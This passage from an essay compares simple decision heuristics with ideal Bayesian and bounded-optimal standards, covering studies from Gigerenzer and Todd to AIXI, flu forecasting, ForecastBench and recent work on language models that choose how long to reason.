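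These victories don't show that ignoring information is useful in itself. *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018), by Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love, relates simple rules to Bayesian regression. Such a regression starts from a prior (an assumption about the likely weights) and revises it as data come in. With a very weak prior, it behaves like ordinary regression. Parpart and her colleagues proved that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, one such model makes the same choices as tallying, and another makes the same choices as Take The Best. Priors of intermediate strength predicted best in their simulations, because they discount the data without ignoring them. On this account, Take The Best does well because its built-in assumptions roughly suit the environment, and a reasoner who held the same assumptions less rigidly would do better.

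### What a demon would do with the same cues

None of the rivals in these contests had the demon's knowledge. Even regression, when fitted to half of a small data set, can only estimate the true weights. Todd and Gigerenzer themselves remark that Laplace's superintelligence "would never overfit because it does not have to make uncertain predictions". A maximizer of expected utility faces uncertainty, but if it knows the right probabilities, it has no weights to estimate and can't overfit either.

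The 1999 book did include one method that comes closer to the ideal. For every combination of facts that two cities can have, it records how often the first city is larger, then picks whichever city is larger more often. No method that uses only these facts can do better on those cities. In *How good are fast and frugal inference heuristics in case of limited knowledge?* (2000), Erdfelder and Brandt report that this method got 80.1% of the German pairs right, against 74.2% for Take The Best. When their simulated people knew only half of the facts, the scores were 71.9% and 66.8%.

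Todd and Gigerenzer complained that Erdfelder and Brandt had used the recognition step where recognition was no better than chance. That is a fair criticism of another of Erdfelder and Brandt's simulations, but it doesn't affect these four figures, because here the simulated people recognized every city.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers an ideal Bayesian's expected payoff. Let s stand for a signal that the reasoner might receive, P(s) for its probability, and EU(a | s) for the expected utility of action a once the signal has arrived. Then:

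max over a of [ Σ P(s) × EU(a | s) ] ≤ Σ P(s) × [ max over a of EU(a | s) ]

The left side is the best the reasoner can expect if it must choose an action before seeing the signal. The right side is the best it can expect if it chooses after seeing the signal. The right side can't be smaller, because a reasoner that has seen the signal can still take the action it would have taken without it.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the first of two cities is the larger. Without further evidence, it is best to choose the first city, which will be right 60% of the time. A signal that is right 80% of the time, whichever city is larger, raises this to 80%, because it is then best to follow the signal. A signal that is right 55% of the time doesn't change the best choice. Even when it favours the second city, the first is still more likely to be larger, by about 55 to 45. So an ideal reasoner who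 takes this signal into account always chooses the first city anyway, and is still right 60% of the time.

Real reasoners often don't know how reliable a signal is. If someone has seen the weaker signal tested only five times, there is about a one in four chance that it was right at least four times by luck. Anyone who takes that record at face value will follow the signal and be right 55% of the time, instead of the 60% they would get by ignoring it. This is a small example of overfitting. Good's reasoner avoids it by assigning a probability to every possible degree of reliability and revising them all correctly as evidence comes in. It also computes the best action without error and without using time or resources, and looking at the evidence doesn't change the situation, as it would if it alerted a rival.

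So the theorem and the contests don't conflict. The contests show that people who must learn from small samples can gain by ignoring some information, but not that a reasoner with the right probabilities would.

### Does the ideal survive as a standard?

Todd and Gigerenzer wanted to judge people by how accurate, fast and frugal their decisions are in the real world, rather than by the laws of logic and probability. Several commentators on their précis thought those laws were still useful as a standard.

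Nick Chater, who later led the 2003 study, argued in *How smart can simple heuristics be?* (2000) that a simulation can show that a heuristic works, but explaining why takes probability or decision theory. The case of the weights 4, 2 and 1 supports him, since it explains the success of Take The Best by comparing it with a weighted sum. Chater and colleagues add that a theory of ideal reasoning can explain good behaviour just as aerodynamics explains the shape of a bird's wing, which no bird has calculated. Todd and Gigerenzer agreed that the two approaches complement each other. Researchers can start from the best solution and simplify it until a mind could carry it out, or start from simple mental abilities and look for useful ways to combine them.

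The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in *Rationality, logic, and fast and frugal heuristics* (2000) that people need to judge whether a decision is rational before they know how it turns out. His example was an experiment in the 1999 book, in which portfolios of widely recognized companies matched and often beat those of professional investors. If success is the only test, buying familiar shares is rational when the market rises and irrational when it falls, and an investor can't apply the test before buying.

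One possible answer is to judge the heuristic by its record in similar conditions. Todd and Gigerenzer say, for instance, that choosing the recognized option is useful only if recognized options are right more than half the time, and a person can check this on past cases. But anyone who reasons this way is estimating how likely the heuristic is to succeed. So probability theory is still the standard for choosing a heuristic, even if nobody uses it to make the decision itself.

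Allen, who had warned that rivals can exploit simple rules, was also troubled by inconsistency. Because Minimalist checks cues in random order, it can judge city A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. Allen doubted that people would make such judgments without some sign of discomfort, and suggested testing people in tasks where the penalty for a mistake exceeds the reward for a right answer. Todd and Gigerenzer cited a simulation by Seth Bullock and Todd, in which artificial foragers had to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Rules that checked one cue at a time still worked when the poison was deadly, although the foragers had to check the cues in a different order. The simulation shows that simple rules can cope with high stakes, but it doesn't address Allen's warning about rivals, because mushrooms don't learn how foragers choose.

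Todd and Gigerenzer's claim that simple rules can also work among rivals has some support. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, two players who copy each other's last move can earn more than two strictly rational players who betray each other throughout. Todd and Gigerenzer also argue that strict logic makes people predictable, but this is a weaker objection to the ideal of unbounded rationality, because in some games the rational strategy is to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the game-theoretic solution is to choose at random.

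In *Sub-optimal reasons for rejecting optimality* (2000), David Shanks and David Lagnado defended optimality, arguing that experts often come close to the best possible performance and that this needn't take enormous computing power. For example, if pegs in a board represent data points and elastic bands connect them to a long rod, the rod will settle along the regression line without any arithmetic. They also described a game in which one button always gives the larger immediate reward, but a player earns most in the long run by always pressing the other. People often learn to play this game almost optimally, which a rule that always takes the larger immediate reward would never do.

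Todd and Gigerenzer replied that an optimizing process is different from an optimal outcome. People can reach the best outcome with a heuristic, without calculating it, and can miss it when they calculate from false assumptions. They are right that excellent performance doesn't prove people are optimizing. But the particular rule tested in the button game still fails, and the ideal can still be used to measure outcomes, which is all that Chater asked for. Their remaining objection is that many real problems have no single ideal answer to measure against, because different assumptions about the situation or the person's goals make different strategies optimal.

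## What does the contrast mean for artificial agents?

Engineers who build an artificial agent, a program or robot that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, must first choose a standard of success. In 1999, Gigerenzer and Todd offered fast-and-frugal heuristics both as models of human thought and as designs that such engineers could use for artificial decision-makers. Todd's *Simple Inference Heuristics versus Complex Decision Machines* made the same case that year to a journal's readers in AI and philosophy. He thought the spirit of Laplace's superintelligence survived in traditional AI's theories of planning and problem solving.

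Gigerenzer's best example came from robotics. Robots that built a complete model of a room and then planned a route through it might need an hour to move a few feet. Some researchers instead programmed robots with simple rules, such as going forward while the path is clear, and backing up and turning slightly when it isn't. These robots were faster and coped better with surprises.

Todd recommended simple rules for some decisions but not all. Acting quickly works well when information is hard to get and small steps make progress, but a crucial and irreversible decision deserves more thought. He also pointed out that a simple rule can depend on a complicated mechanism. A program for choosing the recognized option takes only a few lines, but it needs a system that can recognize the options, and in 1999 no machine recognized faces as well as a two-year-old.

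### Four standards for an agent

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that AI rested on a standard no machine could meet. They compared four standards, which a chess program can illustrate.

Under perfect rationality, an agent maximizes expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed. It needn't be omniscient, but it would have to find the best chess move instantly. Calculative rationality requires only that the agent eventually return the choice that was right when it began to think. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Both standards resemble Gigerenzer's demon of unbounded rationality because neither limits computation.

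A metalevel rational agent chooses its computations as well as its actions. Before each move in a game, it would choose to study exactly the lines of play that let it find the best move within the time limit. This is close to optimization under constraints. Russell and Subramanian object, much as Gigerenzer and Todd do, that choosing computations is often harder than solving the original problem.

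Their own proposal, bounded optimality, applies to the whole program. If M is a machine, E its environment and L(M) the set of programs that M can run, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = arg max V(l, M, E), for l in L(M)

where V is the value of what happens when program l runs on M in E. Designers choose programs, Russell and Subramanian argue, so a standard for programs never demands something that no program can do.

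They illustrate the idea with a mail-sorting machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quick program reads an address in 0.2 seconds and gets 90% right, while a careful one takes a second and gets 98% right. Half the letters reach the bins after 0.5 seconds and half after 1.5 seconds, and the machine has no way to detect which letters are which. The quick program sorts 90% of the letters correctly, but the careful one sorts only 49% correctly because it runs out of time on half of them. A program that runs the quick method first, and then replaces its answer if the careful method finishes in time, sorts 94% correctly. The machine doesn't have to calculate whether more computation is worthwhile, because the designer has already decided that.

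Like resource rationality, bounded optimality avoids the regress by moving the optimizing elsewhere, in this case to the designer, who still has to find the best program. That may be very hard. Russell and Subramanian solve the problem for a simple class of machines and define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, given a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do as well on hard enough problems as the best program does on the original machine.

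Limits can even improve the outcome for everyone. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman on the prisoner's dilemma repeated for a known number of rounds. Players with limited memory can reach an essentially cooperative equilibrium if their memory is small enough relative to the number of rounds, while unbounded players cannot.

In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) tentatively prefer bounded optimality to the other standards, though they warn that it is often difficult to attain. They are surprised that Simon's bounded rationality has remained largely separate from AI.

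### What an ideal agent can teach

The best-known mathematical description of an unbounded agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its particular environment, but assumes that some computer program generates everything it observes. It considers every possible program, discards those that conflict with its observations so far, and gives each remaining program q the weight

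w(q) = 2^(−length of q in bits)

A 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will choose equally well at every later step.

No computer can run AIXI, because no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever produce its next output. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. The computation it needs at each step still doubles with every bit added to the maximum length. A limit of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, allows roughly 10³⁰ programs.

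In their 2018 essay *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant identify a problem that faster computers wouldn't solve. AIXI relates to its environment like someone playing a video game, sending in moves and receiving pictures from outside. It considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it can't consider a world that contains AIXI. A real robot, however, is part of the world it reasons about. Because it is smaller than that world, it can't hold a complete model of it, least of all one that includes a complete model of the robot. Adding hardware doesn't help, because the new hardware is also part of the world. Real agents therefore always operate outside Savage's small worlds, where every possible state is known in advance.

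An ideal model can still help people who build bounded systems. It defines the problem exactly, sets an upper limit on performance, and sometimes suggests an approximation. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI that learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man without being given the rules.

But a designer can't learn from an ideal which shortcuts to take. The careful mail-sorting program would give better answers than the quick one if it had unlimited time, but on the actual belt it sorts far fewer letters correctly. Russell and Subramanian suspected, but couldn't prove, that designs that are right in principle but too slow are often poor starting points for good bounded ones.

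The ideal also depends on assumptions. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI almost certain from the start that any departure from one fixed course of action will end its rewards forever. AIXI then never departs from that course, so it never gets evidence that this belief is wrong.

By December 2009, Kaj Sotala had summarized Gigerenzer's 1996 paper in *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Forum members usually described human thought as a badly made hack that barely approximates the laws of probability. "In the interest of fairness," Sotala presented the opposing view that perfect Bayesian reasoning is intractable and that human methods may be close to the best use of a brain's limited resources.

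One reader took this as evidence that AI might not overtake people as soon as computers matched the brain's speed, since a properly rational system might need ten times the processing power or more. Another expected that early AI systems would also have to be makeshift, with cognitive biases. A third thought the choice between Bayesian inference and evolved human methods left out the best algorithm for the resources available, which is roughly what Russell and Subramanian had proposed. The second reader's guess has held up fairly well. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite several studies in which language models appear irrational, and explain that researchers judge the models by standards other than those they were trained to meet.

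### Stable and unstable worlds

Gigerenzer holds that complex algorithms do best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, and that simple rules do better where things can change unexpectedly. *Psychological AI*, his paper on using human psychology to design algorithms, gives chess and Go as examples of stable problems. In slides for an AI audience in 2021, he claimed only that this pattern is likely, not that it always holds.

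His main example is influenza. In 2009 Google engineers published Google Flu Trends, which estimated what share of visits to American doctors were for flu. They had searched 50 million Google queries for those that best tracked past flu seasons, and combined 45 of them. Their model missed the swine flu outbreak that year, so they enlarged it to about 160 variables. The new version overestimated the share in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google closed the service in 2015.

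Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared it with a rule that uses a single number. The recency heuristic predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's:

pₜ = oₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the prediction for week t, and oₜ₋₁ is the share that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported for the week before. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's predictions were off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and those of Google Flu Trends by 0.38.

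The CDC later revises its reports, so a forecaster at the time would not have had the final figures. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues used the first reports instead, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google's estimates. The rule was still clearly more accurate, but a two-parameter regression, also based on last week's figure, did slightly better at 0.24. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using recent data instead of search queries than for using heuristics instead of statistics. David Lazer and colleagues also reported in 2014 that combining Google's estimates with recent CDC data worked better than using either alone, which suggests that the searches contained useful information.

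The econometrician Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argued that the recency heuristic, which uses last week's value as the forecast, won because it adapts quickly, not because it is simple. Suppose that the share of flu visits varies randomly around an average, with variance σ². A forecaster who always predicts the correct average has an expected squared error of σ². The recency heuristic's is 2σ², because its forecast includes last week's random variation. If the average then shifts by d and the forecaster doesn't notice, the forecaster's expected squared error rises to d² + σ². The recency heuristic makes one bad forecast and then returns to 2σ². After that first week, it does better whenever the shift is larger than σ, the typical size of the random variation.

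Castle pointed out that complex models can adapt too, and that a highly complex one had recently won a large forecasting competition. The recency heuristic also fails in an epidemic that is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, the heuristic always predicts half the true number.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues, in *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* (2022), tested a second rule, which predicts that the latest change will repeat. If cases double from 100 to 200 and then to 400, the rule predicts 300 for the last figure, which is closer than the first rule's prediction but still too low. On the flu data, it was only slightly more accurate than the first rule by one measure and less accurate by another. They also wrote that the question is which models suit which situations, not whether simple or complex models are more accurate in general, a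 position that is easier to defend than a general claim for simple rules.

### Do simple rules beat today's models?

Gigerenzer has extended his claim to language models. In April 2026 he was the guest on *Intuition, Heuristics & Prediction* (2026), an episode of In Conversation with Nathalie Nahai about the limits of such models "in an Unstable World". But the failure of Google Flu Trends is weak evidence about language models, because it was a weighted sum of search terms.

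Forecasts of real events are a better test, since nobody can look up the answers in advance. In ForecastBench, a continuing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, language models and people estimate the probabilities of future events. Forecasts are graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The best models now beat ordinary members of the public, who had outscored every model a year earlier.

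These results count against the idea that complex algorithms are of little use in an uncertain world. But beating the public doesn't show that a language model can beat a good simple rule. Simple rules also fail. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite the historian Allan Lichtman's checklist for American presidential elections, a tallying rule that correctly pointed to Donald Trump in 2016, when polls and data analysts favoured Hillary Clinton. In 2024 Lichtman used it to predict that Kamala Harris would win, but she lost.

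Self-driving cars are another test. In his 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, Gigerenzer predicted that no car would be able to drive itself everywhere, and that cities would instead rebuild their roads to suit the algorithms, with highways closed to human drivers. The pseudonymous blogger performativebafflement quotes this in a hostile review and replies that passengers could already book driverless cars, and that Waymo's had 85% fewer crashes causing injury per mile than human drivers. Waymo's cars operate only in certain areas, so they don't refute the first prediction, but they do count against the second because they share ordinary streets with human drivers.

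Gigerenzer could answer that those streets were more stable than he had thought, but then he would need a test of stability that doesn't depend on whether the algorithm succeeded. The notes to his El Podcast interview list translation beside chess as an area where AI works, although languages change and most sentences that need translating are new. Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept that researchers still have to work out which models work best under which conditions.

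Another argument for simple rules is that models with many adjustable parameters often overfit, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to overfitting in modern neural networks. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern called double descent, in which errors on new cases rise as a model grows, then fall again once it is large enough to fit its training data perfectly.

No machine is a Laplacean demon. Foster (2026) observes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that today's AI agents can invent new courses of action while they run, but remain bounded by their computing power, permissions and connections to other systems. They would still be bounded even if they outperformed every simple rule. A capable agent can also use simple rules itself. For example, a language model that reads the latest CDC report can predict that next week's case numbers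 will be the same, and can drop that rule when cases start doubling.

### Deciding how long to think

Savage's problem of how much to think also applies to language models that reason step by step before answering. Every step takes time and electricity, and many questions can be answered without any reasoning. In the 2025 paper *AdaptThink*, Jiajie Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University trained models to choose between reasoning first and answering at once. During training, a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a small bonus for skipping the reasoning. If the bonus is 0.05, skipping raises the expected reward whenever it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than five percentage points. So a model should skip reasoning on an easy sum that it would get right 98% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it, but should reason on a harder problem where the figures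 are 40% and 70%.

On three sets of mathematics problems, this training cut the average length of a small model's responses by 53% and raised its accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. The trained model makes its choice with the first piece of text it produces, without calculating the value of thinking. As with the mail sorter, the optimizing happens beforehand, although training doesn't guarantee the best possible program.

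Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, build heuristics into an agent more directly. Their simulated household assistant has to interpret vague requests, such as "place a fruit on the table" in a kitchen with apples, oranges and bananas. It first uses logic to rule out objects it couldn't use. It then scores the rest by a form of weighted tallying on three cues: how well each object fits the words, whether it has come up recently, and what this user tends to want in such situations. The assistant acts if the best candidate is far enough ahead, and otherwise asks the user.

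The assistant learns habits from few examples by describing objects through shared features. To find features that belong together, it calculates their "lift":

lift(a, b) = P(a and b) ÷ [P(a) × P(b)]

If 20 of 100 objects have printing on them, 10 have a cover and 8 have both, the lift is 0.08 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1) = 4, so the two features occur together four times as often as they would by chance. The assistant keeps any combination that passes a preset threshold and is common enough, without looking for the best set. It can then apply what it learns about one object to another. If a user often turns on a lamp after asking for a book, the assistant can guess that someone who asks for a newspaper wants the chandelier on.

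Fu and Sridharan report that their system consistently outperformed data-driven alternatives, including language models. They designed it for open-ended uncertainty but tested it in a simulated home where the programmers had already described the rooms, the objects and the effects of each action. The system also includes a language model, GPT-5.1.
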